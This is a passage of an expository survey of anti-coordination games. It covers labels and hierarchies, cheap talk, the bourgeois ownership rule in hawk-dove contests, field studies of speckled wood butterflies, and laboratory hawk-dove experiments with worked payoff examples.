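At R = 2 this equals 3 − 1.75/n, which is 2.65 with five labels and 2.98 with 101. An even number of labels can't be perfectly balanced. Herold and Kuzmics show that in a conflict game with four labels, some label always earns less than another when all four are in use, so no ESS exists. A circle of three can still be neutrally stable if its members defect on anyone with the fourth label.

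### Why equality wastes less than hierarchy

Labels can also form a hierarchy, in which players defect against anyone with a lower label and cooperate with anyone with a higher one. In a conflict game the top label takes over, as red did. In a specialization game every label survives, but each is less common than the one above it. With T = 3 and S = 2, each label is four ninths as common as the one above, so with three labels the population is 61% top, 27% middle and 12% bottom.

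The table shows the average payoffs. A dash marks a number of labels that cannot form an equal circle.

| Labels available | Hierarchy, specialization | Equal circle, specialization | Hierarchy, R = 2 | Equal circle, R = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1.75 | – | 1.25 | – |
| 3 | 1.90 | 2.07 | 1.25 | 2.42 |
| 5 | 1.98 | 2.24 | 1.25 | 2.65 |
| Number grows without limit | 2 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 3 |

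Players clash only when they have the same label, which happens least often when all labels are equally common. In a circle, players with each label defect against as many other labels as they yield to, so nobody gains by switching when the labels are equally common. In a hierarchy, players prefer the top label until it is so common that clashes between players who have it cancel its advantage. Even with unlimited ranks, the top rank in the specialization game contains 56% of players, and 38% of all meetings are between players of the same rank.

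Members of the bottom rank yield to everyone else, so they can never average more than S. In equilibrium every rank earns the same, so the top rank can't average more than S either.

This waste arises because anyone can adopt the top label. In Staab's model, where players gamble to create differences in wealth, nobody can choose to be rich. If the gamble's possible outcomes form a continuous range, two players almost never end up with equal wealth, and every meeting can have one leader and one follower. This hierarchy avoids clashes altogether, but its members bear the cost of the gambles, whereas labels in Herold and Kuzmics's model are free.

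### When a new label appears

A circle that is stable with three labels may not remain stable when a fourth is added. Suppose that at R = 2 some players begin to wear purple, which in effect marks them as committed defectors, and everyone else yields to them. A purple player earns 5 from every other colour and 1.25 from its own, while the others earn 1 from purple. Purple takes over, and the average payoff falls from 2.42 to 1.25.

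Residents could prevent this by always defecting against purple wearers, which would limit their payoff to 1. But selection cannot favour this response before purple appears. In the abstract of the 2020 journal version, Herold and Kuzmics accordingly describe egalitarian structures as "more fragile in conflict games".

The same event does little harm in the specialization game. Purple again spreads at first, but yielding to it gives a higher payoff than clashing with it, so it stops at 54% of the population. The average payoff falls only from 2.07 to 2.03, and all four labels survive.

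A new label can turn a hierarchy into a circle. Herold and Kuzmics consider three ranked labels and add a fourth, whose players defect against the top and bottom ranks but yield to the middle one. Top-ranked players defect against the middle rank, middle-ranked players against the newcomers, and newcomers against the top rank. With T = 3 and S = 2, players in this circle can earn an average of 2.07 when its three labels are equally common. Bottom-ranked players still yield to everyone and earn 2, so their label dies out.

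### Labels as costless messages

Choosing a label just before a meeting is equivalent to sending a message that doesn't bind the sender or directly change the payoffs. Economists call such messages cheap talk, and Joseph Farrell applied the idea to anti-coordination games in 1987. In his model, both players announce "defect" or "cooperate" at the same time, for a fixed number of rounds. They then play the actions they announced in the first round where their announcements differed. If their announcements never differed, they randomize.

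Herold and Kuzmics point out that this is a hierarchy. Each possible series of announcements acts as a label, and a player who announces "defect" in every round has the highest-ranked one. With T = 3 and S = 2, one round of talk raises the average payoff from 1.2 to 1.75, and a second raises it to 1.96. Further rounds bring it closer to 2 but never above it. In a conflict game, everyone would announce "defect" every time, so the talk would have no effect.

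The limitation comes from the meaning Farrell gives the messages. Two rounds of talk produce four possible sequences of announcements, three of which could form a circle instead. In the running example at R = 2, players who used only those three would earn 2.42.

Hurkens and Schlag (1999), in *Communication, Coordination, and Efficiency in Evolutionary One-Population Models*, had already found both hierarchies and circles in a specialization game where matching actions pay nothing. They also found that, for payoffs in the ratio 3 to 2, a circle resists any group of mutants smaller than 40% of the population, however many messages are available. A hierarchy becomes easier to invade as messages are added, because mutants can use a few of its rarest messages to form a circle among themselves. This pays them more when they meet each other, and they lose little against residents, who rarely send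 those messages.

This is a reason to expect circles rather than hierarchies when many labels are available, at least in specialization games. But Herold and Kuzmics mention that hierarchies are common in real societies and may be easier for people to understand. A player in a hierarchy only has to know which label ranks higher, whereas a player in a large circle has to remember a separate convention for each pair of labels.

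#### Coordination games and the prisoner's dilemma

In coordination games, messages can help a population leave a bad equilibrium. Banerjee and Weibull (2000), in *Neutrally Stable Outcomes in Cheap-Talk Coordination Games*, study a game with payoffs of 2 in the good equilibrium and 1 in the bad one. Both equilibria remain neutrally stable when players can send messages. In the other neutrally stable populations, players use n messages equally often. They play the good equilibrium when their messages differ and the bad one when their messages match, so the average payoff is 2 − 1/n. If a player sends a message outside these n, residents respond with an action that leaves that player worse off.

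Such a population loses payoff when partners send the same message, as labelled players do in an anti-coordination game. In a coordination game the loss is only a matter of convention, since both partners could switch to the better action, but two players with the same label in an anti-coordination game have no way to decide which of them should yield.

The option of staying silent also has opposite effects in the two classes of games. Hurkens and Schlag find in the published version of their work, *Evolutionary Insights on the Willingness to Communicate* (2003), that evolution guarantees the efficient outcome in coordination games only if players can refuse to take part in the talk. If nobody in an inefficient population is silent, players' responses to silence can drift until they answer it with the better action, and silent players then earn a higher payoff than those who talk.

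When players need to choose different actions and enough messages are available, forcing everyone to talk leads to the highest payoff. A silent player neither sends a message nor hears the partner's, so no convention can make it yield. Silence therefore identifies a committed defector, and its partners do best by yielding. If players can stay silent, even an unlimited number of messages would bring an average payoff of at most 2.4 when T = 3 and S = 2, with about a fifth of players staying silent and taking the better role. Herold and Kuzmics doubt that this problem arises with visible labels, because a player would have to show its partner that it was ignoring the partner's label.

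Labels can't sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, players who wear red and cooperate only with other reds would earn 3 from each other and could spread among defectors. But a player can also wear red and defect, which earns 5 from each red cooperator. Since defection is the best reply to every action, a label gives neither player a reason to cooperate. Players may still use labels, but in a stable population they all defect. Visible preferences could protect cooperation in the same game because, unlike labels, they showed how a player would behave.

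### Seeing the partner's tag but not one's own

Labels assign roles only if players know their own label as well as their partner's. In several snowdrift models, players see their partner's label but not their own. These models draw on a 2008 experiment in which Dennis and colleagues marked some hens in a flock on the back of the neck, where a hen can see whether others are marked but not whether she is. The marked hens suffered more aggression and weighed less than their unmarked companions.

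Escobedo and Laruelle (2013), in *Emergence of cooperation in heterogeneous population*, model a population with two tags in fixed proportions. Offspring inherit a strategy but receive a tag at random. Each player can cooperate with everyone, nobody, or only players with one of the two tags. In their snowdrift game, a cooperator does the full work even when its partner also cooperates, so R equals S.

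A player can't predict what a partner will do from the partner's tag, because the partner responds to the player's own tag, which the player can't see. Cooperating with one tag and defecting against the other is therefore no better than cooperating at random with the same frequency. In Escobedo and Laruelle's equations, a strategy's growth depends only on how often it cooperates overall. More cooperative strategies spread if the population cooperates less than the mixed equilibrium requires, and shrink if it cooperates more. In one of their simulations, cooperation starts at 25% and rises to the equilibrium rate of about 89%. Many combinations of the four strategies can produce that rate, and selection doesn't favour one over another.

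Tags can still determine who suffers. Take the running example at R = 2, with 25% of players unmarked and 75% marked, and suppose that everyone cooperates with unmarked partners and defects on marked ones. When players with different tags meet, the marked player cooperates and the unmarked player defects. Two players with the same tag take the same action. One player cooperates and the other defects in 37.5% of meetings, and both defect in 56.25%, the same shares as in a population without tags. The average payoff is also the same, at 1.25, but unmarked players earn 4.25 and marked players earn 0.25. This fits the hens' experience, although Escobedo and Laruelle leave open how much hens use such marks to tell each other apart.

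If these players knew their own tags, partners with different tags could keep their opposite roles, while partners with the same tag randomized. With the same shares of marked and unmarked players, the average payoff would rise from 1.25 to about 1.91. Marked players would still do worse, but the unmarked group couldn't take over as red did, because nobody can change tags in this model.

*Evolution of Cooperation in the Snowdrift Game with Incomplete Information* analyses a similar population and finds that conditional cooperators are the type least likely to go extinct. Here, the term means players who cooperate with partners who have one tag and defect against those with the other, not players who respond to the partner's action. Escobedo and Laruelle's equations suggest that conditional cooperators last longer because they cooperate at an intermediate rate, so selection acts on them less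 strongly than on players who always cooperate or always defect.

Players can also differ in ways that neither partner sees. In *Conformism across games*, Rozzi (2025) studies a population of conformists, who copy the majority, and rational players, who choose the best reply to the population but lose some payoff to the mental effort of working it out. If this loss is large enough, conformists become the majority and all choose one action, while the rational players all choose the other.

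This divides the population into roles but doesn't pair each defector with a cooperator, because partners still meet at random. With T = 0.8, S = 0.5, R = 0.2, P = 0 and a cognitive cost of 0.2, one stable population is 73% conformists, who all defect. Both players then defect in 53% of meetings, compared with 30% at the mixed equilibrium, and the average payoff falls from 0.36 to 0.22.

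## Territory owners and intruders

In Herold and Kuzmics's model, players can switch to whichever label earns more, so in a conflict game with two labels, the label that has to yield dies out. An animal that reaches an occupied territory cannot choose to have arrived first. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, showed that the difference between owner and intruder can settle disputes on its own if each animal fights when it owns the territory and retreats when it is the intruder. Biologists call this the "bourgeois" strategy.

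Players who follow the ownership rule act on their own role, as owner or intruder, and ignore their partner's type. An owner therefore fights every intruder, even one that is certain to fight back, whereas a conditional defector would yield to such an opponent. But when everyone follows the rule, intruders always retreat, so each meeting pairs a defecting owner with a cooperating intruder. Two conditional defectors would also form a cooperate-defect pair if they had some way to decide which of them should yield.

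### A prize of 2 and an injury of 4

In the biologists' hawk-dove game, two animals compete for a resource that adds V to the winner's number of offspring. A hawk fights until it wins or suffers an injury, which reduces its offspring by C. A dove only displays, and retreats if the other attacks. Two hawks are equally likely to win, so each averages (V − C)/2. Two doves average V/2 each. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets V and the dove gets nothing. Fighting corresponds to defection, so T = V, R = V/2, S = 0 and P = (V − C)/2. The game is an anti-coordination game if C is greater than V, and a prisoner's dilemma if C is less than V.

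If V is 2 and C is 4, a hawk gets 2 against a dove and −1 against another hawk, while a dove gets 1 against another dove and 0 against a hawk. Without roles, the population settles at a point where each animal fights with probability V/C, or one half. A quarter of meetings are then fights, and each animal gets 0.5 on average.

Suppose each animal is the owner in half of its meetings and the intruder in the other half. The table shows what different strategies earn in a population that follows the ownership rule.

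| Strategy | Payoff as owner | Payoff as intruder | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership rule | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Always fight | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Always yield | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Reverse rule (yield as owner, fight as intruder) | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Any departure from the rule lowers an animal's payoff, so the rule is an ESS. The rule also solves both problems that conditional defectors faced in the first section. Ownership decides who yields, and committed defectors can't invade because owners fight back. In the running snowdrift example, players who follow the rule earn 3 on average and a committed defector earns 2.5, whether R is 2 or 4. Unlike labels, roles can produce stable heterogeneous pairs at R = 4, because Maynard Smith and Parker assume that an animal's strategy doesn't affect how often it is an owner.

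The reverse rule is equally stable. If everyone yields as an owner and fights as an intruder, the same table applies with "owner" and "intruder" swapped. Animals that follow this rule average 1, pure hawks and pure doves average 0.5, and an animal that fights as an owner and yields as an intruder averages 0. As Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006) note in *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior*, animals could just as well settle contests by which of them faces the sun.

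### Why players with roles stop randomizing

When two opponents always have different roles, the mixed equilibrium is no longer evolutionarily stable. Reinhard Selten proved this in *A note on evolutionarily stable strategies in asymmetric animal conflicts* (1978), a working paper that appeared in print in 1980. Every ESS in such a game is a strict pure equilibrium, meaning that it specifies one action for each role and a player who changes either action does worse.

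Geritz (2011) gives a short proof in the lecture notes *Evolution and the Theory of Games*. One direction follows immediately, because no rare mutant can spread if every departure from the resident strategy lowers a player's payoff. For the other direction, suppose that residents could act differently as intruders without earning less from resident owners. A mutant that makes this change but still acts like a resident when it is an owner earns as much from residents as they earn from each other. The population can then keep the mutant out only if residents do better against it than it does against other mutants.

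Selection cannot remove a mutant that differs from residents only as an intruder, because residents earn no more than the mutant does against a mutant opponent. As owners, residents and mutants act identically, so they earn the same against a mutant intruder. As intruders, they act differently, but a mutant owner behaves like a resident owner, against whom both ways of intruding earn the same payoff. A player who randomizes at equilibrium is always open to such a mutant, because both of its actions must earn the same.

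Without roles, the mixed equilibrium for V = 2 and C = 4 resists a mutant that always fights, as the first section showed. With roles, a mutant can fight whenever it intrudes and still randomize as an owner. Residents and mutants both average 0 against this mutant, so its frequency can drift. If drift makes intruders fight more than half the time, owners do better by yielding, and the population moves towards the reverse rule. Drift towards less fighting by intruders leads to the ownership rule. Owners and intruders thus separate as the buyers and sellers did in the first section, even though every animal belongs to one population and takes both roles.

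Selten's theorem requires opponents to have different roles, but they need not know each other's roles. *Strict and Symmetric Correlated Equilibria Are the Distributions of the ESS's* shows that the possible outcomes are then those an adviser could produce by privately recommending an action to each player, if the advice favoured neither player and anyone who ignored it would do worse.

At R = 4 in the snowdrift game, the average payoff under such a system can exceed the 3 that heterogeneous pairs earn. Suppose there are three roles, and each player sees only its own. Players in the first role defect and the others cooperate. The first and second roles meet in 35% of encounters, the first and third in another 35%, and the second and third in the remaining 30%. A cooperator then faces a defector 54% of the time, just above the 50% threshold at which cooperation becomes worthwhile. The average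 payoff is 3.3, because some pairs cooperate without either player knowing that it could safely have defected.

### Butterflies in patches of sunlight

The best-known test of the ownership rule used speckled wood butterflies. Males wait for females in patches of sunlight on the forest floor and chase other males away in brief spiral flights. Nick Davies watched them for five weeks in the summer of 1976 in Wytham Woods, near Oxford, and published the results in 1978. He later described the experiments to Sridhar (2018) for *Revisiting Davies 1978*.

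Davies first caught owners in a net, and each time a male from the tree canopy came down and began to defend the empty patch. Intruders therefore wanted the territories from which they normally retreated. Davies then released the original owner after a newcomer had settled. The newcomer won every time, even if it had been there only a minute or two and the original owner had held the patch for hours. Owners that Davies released onto empty patches soon resumed their defence, which suggests that the net had not harmed them.

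In five cases, Davies slipped a second male into an occupied patch without the first one noticing. When the two eventually met, they fought much harder than usual. The ownership rule predicts this when both males behave as owners. Selten's theorem does not cover such meetings because the opponents have the same role.

Maynard Smith and Parker had already described two similar cases. In an experiment with hamadryas baboons, Hans Kummer gave a male 15 minutes to bond with an unfamiliar female while a second male watched. The second male then avoided conflict with the first. When Kummer later reversed the males' roles with another female, the first arrival again kept her, so a fixed difference in strength cannot explain both results. Lawrence Gilbert let two male swallowtail butterflies occupy the same hilltop on alternate days for two weeks. When he released both there on the same day, they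 had a long and damaging fight. But according to Yee's *Ownership and Trade from Evolutionary Games* (2018), a virus killed the butterflies before Gilbert completed the study, and he never published it.

Later work on speckled woods did not confirm Davies's main result. Contests were not always brief, since the fights that Wickman and Wiklund (1983) filmed for *Territorial defence and its seasonal decline in the speckled wood butterfly* averaged 50 and 85 seconds on the first two days. More importantly, Leimar and McNamara (2023) report in *Game theory in biology*, a review of the field's first 50 years, that owners that left their territory for a while usually won it back from the newcomer. If only residency mattered, the returning male should have retreated as the intruder.

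One proposed explanation for Davies's result was that males warm up while they sit in the sun, and the warmer male wins. Kemp and Wiklund (2004), in *Residency effects in animal contests*, tested this in experiments on two populations of speckled woods and ruled it out. They also rejected the idea that residency is an arbitrary cue. Their results suggest that naturally aggressive males win territories, stay there and become even more likely to win because they have won before. *Personality traits influence contest outcome, and vice versa, in a territorial butterfly* (2019) supports part of this account. Among males with no contest experience, more active ones won more often, while age and body shape made little difference.

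Davies now thinks that he adopted the arbitrary-cue explanation too quickly. He suspects that intruders retreated because there were enough sunny patches for nearly every male to get one eventually, so none was worth a serious fight. A patch does have some value, since residents mated about twice as often as non-residents in a cage experiment with one sunny patch (Bergman, Gotthard and colleagues, 2007, *Mating success of resident versus non-resident males in a territorial butterfly*). But the low value of a patch explains only why contests were short, not why the newcomer always beat the original owner.

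A more radical objection is that the males may not know they are competing. *Agonistic display or courtship behavior?* (Takeuchi, 2016) argues that each male chases the other because it might be a receptive female, and gives up when this seems too unlikely. A wider review, *Reexamining Sexual and Species Recognition in Butterflies* (Takeuchi and Muramatsu, 2026), finds no evidence that butterflies recognize rivals. In one experiment it cites, male *Graphium sarpedon* tried to mate with 28 of 32 dead females, but also with 20 of 31 dead males.

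If this is right, the chases are not hawk-dove contests, and resident males may win simply because they chase for longer. But the argument depends on choosing the simplest explanation. Experiments in which males court other males show that males make mistakes, but don't rule out some ability to recognize a rival.

### Stronger owners and more valuable territories

Owners might also win because they are better fighters or have more to lose. Strong animals are more likely to gain territories, so owners may be stronger than intruders on average. An owner that has explored a territory or driven off its neighbours may value the site more than a newcomer does. Leimar and McNamara think these are probably the main reasons owners of all kinds tend to win.

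John Krebs removed great tits from their territories and released them after replacements had held the territories for different lengths of time. The longer a replacement had been there, the harder it was for the original owner to evict it. Davies had expected the same result in butterflies, but points out that a patch of sunlight moves across the forest floor during the day, so its owner has little chance to learn about the site.

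These explanations don't necessarily exclude the ownership rule, because even a small advantage can determine which rule evolves. Suppose the territory is worth 2.5 to its owner and 1.5 to an intruder, and injury still subtracts 4. In a population that ignores roles and fights half the time, an owner earns 0.875 by fighting and 0.625 by yielding. An intruder earns 0.125 by fighting and 0.375 by yielding. The ownership rule therefore spreads, while the reverse rule earns less than the residents.

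Once the ownership rule is established, intruders always yield, even though the territory is worth only modestly less to them than to owners. Maynard Smith and Parker found the same pattern in contests of persistence, where the animal willing to continue longer wins. They call a rule "paradoxical" if it gives victory to the animal with less to gain or less fighting ability. Such a rule may be stable once everyone follows it, but it could not evolve from a population that ignores the difference in value.

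A large enough difference in strength makes the paradoxical rule unstable as well. If the prize is worth 2 to both animals, Geritz's condition implies that a stronger animal will yield to a weaker one only if it would win less than two thirds of fights between them, because above that level it does better by fighting.

Evidence that owners have an advantage is therefore not enough to refute a convention. Takeuchi's review of butterflies also shows that the advantages differ widely between species. Owners are larger than intruders in seven species and smaller in one, and studies of seven species found no difference. In the hairstreak *Chrysozephyrus smaragdinus*, males that have held a territory longer tend to chase longer and win, whatever their physical condition.

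Kokko and colleagues argue that many experiments measure the wrong thing. The theory predicts whether an intruder will challenge an owner, but most studies record who wins after a fight has begun. If intruders respect ownership, most encounters end without a fight, so these studies miss them. In one study of cichlid fish, intruders retreated without a fight in 95% of encounters, and the analysis excluded those encounters. However, an intruder that leaves at once may never have wanted the territory, so its retreat may not show respect for ownership.

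The two measures can lead to different conclusions. *The Effects of Residency and Body Size on Contest Initiation and Outcome* (Umbers, Osborne and Keogh, 2012) reports staged contests between tawny dragon lizards. Size, residency and starting the fight all affected which lizard won, but residency was the best predictor of which one started it. In Kemp and Wiklund's experiments, contests between speckled wood butterflies always began immediately. Kokko and colleagues therefore interpret these butterflies as not respecting ownership. In their view, every male is willing to fight, and residents win because the stronger fighters have become residents.

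Peaceful contests are also hard to interpret. In *Buzzing boundaries* (2025), researchers ran 18 trials in which they put a second caterpillar on a leaf whose tip another caterpillar occupied. When intruders entered the territory, residents made vibrating signals 9.5 times as often as intruders did, and neither side bit or pushed. Residents would signal more if the caterpillars followed an ownership rule, but also if residents valued the leaf tip more than intruders did.

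### Why the reverse rule is rare

The social spider *Oecobius civitas* is the usual example of the reverse rule. These spiders live in groups, but each has its own web and hiding place. According to Geritz, a spider driven from its web runs into a neighbour's, and that owner leaves and enters another web, so one intrusion can displace many spiders. Kokko and colleagues know of only one other reported case, the goldeye, a fish observed in captivity. The spider example is open to dispute, and a chain of displacements doesn't show what an owner would lose by staying to fight.

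In 1982, Maynard Smith suggested that the reverse rule, under which owners give way to intruders, is rare because it leads to chains of displacement. If every intruder displaces an owner, who then displaces another, no animal stays in one place long enough to breed. Kokko and colleagues tested this idea in a model where the value of a territory and the cost of fighting depend on how the population behaves. Owners breed until they die or lose their territory. Animals without territories, known as floaters, can challenge an owner or wait for one to die, and the loser of a fight sometimes dies.

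The interruption to breeding doesn't eliminate the reverse rule, which remains stable in this model whenever full respect for ownership does. But the reverse rule seldom evolves from a population where everyone fights. Kokko and colleagues tried 1,000 random combinations of death rates, fighting risks and rates of finding territories. In 592 cases, floaters came to respect ownership at least some of the time, and in 398 the population continued to fight. The reverse rule evolved in only 10 cases, and in those, owners' death rate from causes other than fighting averaged 44 times that of floaters.

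When floaters fight more, more of them die, and the survivors don't have to wait as long for a vacancy, so waiting becomes more attractive than fighting. With fewer floaters, however, owners face fewer challenges, so a territory is worth more and they have more reason to defend it.

This difference often leads to partial respect, where owners always defend their territory and floaters challenge them only some of the time. Selten's theorem rules out such a mixture when payoffs are fixed. Here it can be stable because more frequent challenges make waiting more profitable, which reduces the advantage of challenging. In one example, floaters challenge owners in about 40% of encounters. When Kokko and colleagues add differences in strength, the figure falls to 23%, because 94% of owners are strong but only 48% of floaters are. Differences in strength thus reinforce respect for ownership, but the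 model can produce that respect without them.

### When intruders have nothing to lose

Respect for ownership can break down if some animals never become owners. Grafen argued in 1987 that if animals can reproduce only by winning, they have no reason to follow a rule that always makes them lose. Yee seems to reach the opposite conclusion, using a version of hawk-dove in which the ownership rule is stable as long as an animal has any chance of being an owner. With V = 2 and C = 4, an animal that owns the territory in one meeting out of ten averages 0.2 by following the rule and −0.7 by always fighting.

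The two results differ because Yee keeps the cost of injury, C, fixed. Injury affects evolution only by reducing an animal's later reproduction. An intruder that is unlikely to reproduce later loses little from injury, so C falls as territories become harder to obtain. If C drops below V, fighting becomes the best reply to both actions, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma in which neither rule can survive.

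Leimar and McNamara find that deadly fights occur mainly in species where losing a contest leaves little chance of reproducing later. Newly emerged honeybee queens, for example, fight to the death because at most one of them can inherit the colony. Speckled wood males that lost a contest in Wytham Woods still had a good chance of reproducing later, since most of those waiting in the canopy eventually got a patch of sunlight.

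## People playing hawk-dove in the laboratory

Biologists watching a territorial contest have to guess how much each animal stands to gain from the territory and lose by fighting. In laboratory games, researchers choose the payoffs, pay them in cash and decide what each player knows. The players don't reproduce, but they can switch to actions that earn more, and this learning should push a group in the same direction as selection.

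### One group or two

In *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011) tested the prediction that a single population settles into a mix of defection and cooperation, while with two populations, one defects and the other cooperates. They set T = 15, R = 9, S = 3 and P = 0. Dividing these payoffs by three gives the running example with R = 3, the version in which two diggers split the work evenly. At the mixed equilibrium, two thirds of players defect and the average payoff is 5, compared with an average of 9 in a cooperate-defect pair.

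Each of the eight sessions had 12 students (10 in one case) and 20 periods of two minutes. Subjects could switch between two neutrally named actions whenever they liked and immediately saw their earnings change. At any moment, a subject earned the average payoff from playing a set of opponents rather than an individual partner. In half of the periods, the opponents were everyone else in the session. In the other half, the software divided the session into two fixed groups, and each subject played only the members of the other group. Subjects didn't know which group they belonged to or which kind of matching was in force, so they couldn't agree on which group should yield.

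With one population, the share of defectors reached about two thirds within seconds and stayed there. With two populations, the gap between the groups' shares of defectors grew to 60 percentage points by the end of a period. The same two groups differed by only 23 points in one-population periods, where chance alone would produce a gap of about 21.

Separation raised earnings from 55% of the maximum to 77%, and earnings were still rising when the experiment ended. Most of the benefit went to the group that defected. In a fully separated session, members of the yielding group would earn 3, less than the 5 they could expect from mixing, so they had a strong reason to resist separation.

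Which group yielded depended partly on chance, because the software gave every subject a random action at the start of each period. Sometimes these actions put one group above the equilibrium rate of defection and the other below it. If the group above that rate had ended the previous period as the defectors, it became the defectors again about 90% of the time. If the other group was above it, either group was about equally likely to become the defectors.

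In the later two-population periods, subjects didn't simply resume their old roles. Defection first rose sharply and began to fall only after 10 or 15 seconds. Oprea and colleagues suggest that the groups may have been carrying on a short vendetta.

### Meetings within and between groups

Real groups are rarely so separate. A trader may use the same approach to bargain with visitors and with neighbours. In *Equilibrium Selection with Coupled Populations in Hawk-Dove Games*, Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2016) varied κ, the share of a player's payoff that came from the other group. When κ is 0, players meet only their own group, and when κ is 1, they meet only the other group.

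Their theory predicts that the groups begin to separate when κ rises above one half. Players then mostly meet members of the other group, so a small difference between the groups grows, as it did between the buyers and sellers in the first section. When κ is below one half, players mostly meet members of their own group, and the difference shrinks.

Complete separation, in which everyone in the first group defects and everyone in the second cooperates, requires a higher κ. A member of the second group then faces defectors in a share κ of its meetings, and with the payoffs that Oprea and colleagues used, cooperation is the best reply only if κ is at least two thirds. For values of κ between one half and two thirds, the first group should defect while the second remains mixed. In the running example, this middle range is 50% to 75% at R = 2 and disappears at R = 4.

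Benndorf and colleagues tested these predictions with the same payoffs on 144 participants in Düsseldorf. In each of six sessions, two groups of 12 played six 210-second periods, each with a different κ. The next table shows the gap between the two groups' defection rates during the last minute.

| κ | Predicted gap | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.2 and 0.4 | 0 | 0 to 0.13 |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | About 0.15 in three sessions; 0.31, 0.37 and 0.65 in the others |
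| 0.8 | 1 | 0.70 to 0.95 in five sessions, 0.45 in one |
| 1 | 1 | 0.93 on average |

At κ = 1 the groups separated further than in the earlier experiment, perhaps because players had almost twice as long and could see both groups' average behaviour on screen. Most of the remaining deviation came from the yielding group, where almost 20% still defected in several sessions. Benndorf and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to reverse the roles, and at κ = 0.8 the roles did switch several times in some sessions. A simpler explanation is that the yielding group loses less from mistakes: once the groups have separated, a yielder who defects loses 3, while a defector who cooperates loses 6.

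When theory predicted mixing, subjects defected somewhat less than two thirds of the time. *Perturbed Best Response Dynamics in a Hawk–Dove Game* (Benndorf and Martínez-Martínez, 2017) shows that random variation in behaviour can account for both this shortfall and the incomplete separation. If people sometimes choose without regard to payoffs, a rate of two thirds falls towards one half, and separated groups stop short of 0% and 100% defection. Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2021) extended the experiment to 48 variants of coupled games. The theory again predicted behaviour well, with some systematic deviations.

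### Learning from a few encounters

Participants in these experiments saw on screen how the opposing players were behaving on average. Outside the laboratory, people usually know only what a few others have done. Arigapudi and colleagues, whose example with samples of one and three appeared in the first section, derive a general condition for when such limited knowledge prevents separation.

Suppose that two populations have almost separated, but a small share ε of each still acts atypically. A newcomer who observes k members of the other population has a chance of about kε of seeing an atypical one. In the yielding population, seeing one unexpected cooperator makes the newcomer defect if

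k < 1 + (T − R)/(S − P).

In the defecting population, seeing one unexpected defector makes the newcomer cooperate if

k ≤ 1 + (S − P)/(T − R).

The two conditions differ slightly because Arigapudi and colleagues assume that newcomers cooperate when both actions look equally good. For each population, every sample size within the limit is multiplied by the share of newcomers who use it, and the results are added. If the product of the two sums is greater than 1, atypical behaviour spreads, and the populations end in a mixture from any start except complete separation.

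At R = 2, the limits are 4 and 1⅓, and separation fails whenever most but not all newcomers observe one player and the rest observe three. At R = 4, both limits are 2 and the product cannot exceed 1, so errors of this kind cannot build up.

People may also learn by trial and error, testing each action k times and keeping the one with the higher average payoff. The limits are then (T − P)/(S − P) and (T − P)/(T − R), which both equal 5 at R = 4. A newcomer who tries each action twice against partners who mostly cooperate usually earns a total of 8 from cooperating and 10 from defecting. But meeting one defector while defecting reduces the 10 to 5, so the newcomer cooperates. Against partners who mostly defect, the totals are usually 2 from cooperating and 0 from defecting, but meeting one cooperator while defecting raises the 0 to 5, so the newcomer defects. Each atypical player therefore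 produces about two atypical newcomers in the other population. Heterogeneous pairs at R = 4 can survive when people observe others' actions and know the payoffs, but they break down when people judge each action by two trials.

In coordination games, by contrast, *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* (2023) finds that small samples can keep players mismatched only if sample sizes differ between players.

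Arigapudi and colleagues propose an experiment in which subjects see only their own opponents. Duffy and Feltovich (2010) had already used a similar arrangement for another purpose in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*. Their 192 subjects, mostly undergraduates in Pittsburgh, played chicken with T = 9, R = 7, S = 3 and P = 0. Opponents changed from round to round, and subjects learned only the results of their own meetings. In the 20 rounds played without advice, both players defected in 15.9% of meetings, almost exactly the 16% expected in the mixed equilibrium.

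In nine of the 16 sessions, one side, row or column, cooperated noticeably more than the other, but the gap grew over time in only three. This fits the idea that limited information prevents separation, though 20 rounds may also have been too few. Oprea and colleagues report that in a 1996 experiment by Friedman, with 10 to 16 rounds, two populations came within one player of complete separation in only 14% of cases.

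The number of past plays people sample may also determine which population gets the better role. *Memory Retrieval and Harshness of Conflict in the Hawk-Dove Game* (Bilancini, Boncinelli and colleagues, 2021) models two populations whose members choose a best reply to a random sample of past plays, with occasional mistakes. In the very long run, such populations spend most of their time in the arrangement that takes the fewest mistakes to reach.

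In their model, the population that remembers less does better in the running example at R = 2. A player is willing to defect if at least a quarter of the sampled opponents cooperated. Suppose "greens" sample four past plays and "blues" sample twelve. If the greens are cooperating and the blues defecting, one mistaken act of cooperation by a blue can be enough to make a green defect. If the roles are reversed, it takes three such mistakes by greens to make a blue defect. The greens therefore defect most of the time.

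Bilancini and colleagues find the opposite when conflict is harsh, meaning that the loss from injury is more than twice the value of the prize. In that case, the population with the larger sample gets the better role.

### Traffic lights and taking turns

When two drivers reach a crossing together, a traffic light shows one green and the other red. The driver with the green light goes and the other waits, and each does best to obey as long as the other does. In 1974 Robert Aumann generalized this idea as correlated equilibrium. A device chooses a pair of actions with probabilities that both players know, then shows each player only their own action. The probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if neither player can gain by disobeying while the other obeys.

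Let h be the probability that the device tells the first player to defect and the second to cooperate, and let the reverse have the same probability. Let d be the probability that it tells both to defect and c the probability that it tells both to cooperate, so that 2h + d + c = 1. A player told to defect gains T − R by obeying if the partner cooperates and loses S − P if the partner defects. Obeying is therefore a best reply if

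h(T − R) ≥ d(S − P).

For a player told to cooperate, the condition is

h(S − P) ≥ c(T − R).

In the running example, these conditions become 3h ≥ d and h ≥ 3c when R = 2, and h ≥ d and h ≥ c when R = 4. An ordinary traffic light, with h = 1/2, satisfies all four and gives an average payoff of 3.

At R = 4, a device that a third of the time tells both players to cooperate raises the average payoff to 3.33. As in the previous section's three-role example, a player told to cooperate doesn't know whether the partner will cooperate too.

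A correlated equilibrium can also leave players worse off. If the device at R = 4 sometimes tells both players to defect, and does so a third of the time, obeying is still a best reply, but the average payoff is 2, less than the 2.5 that players would earn by randomizing.

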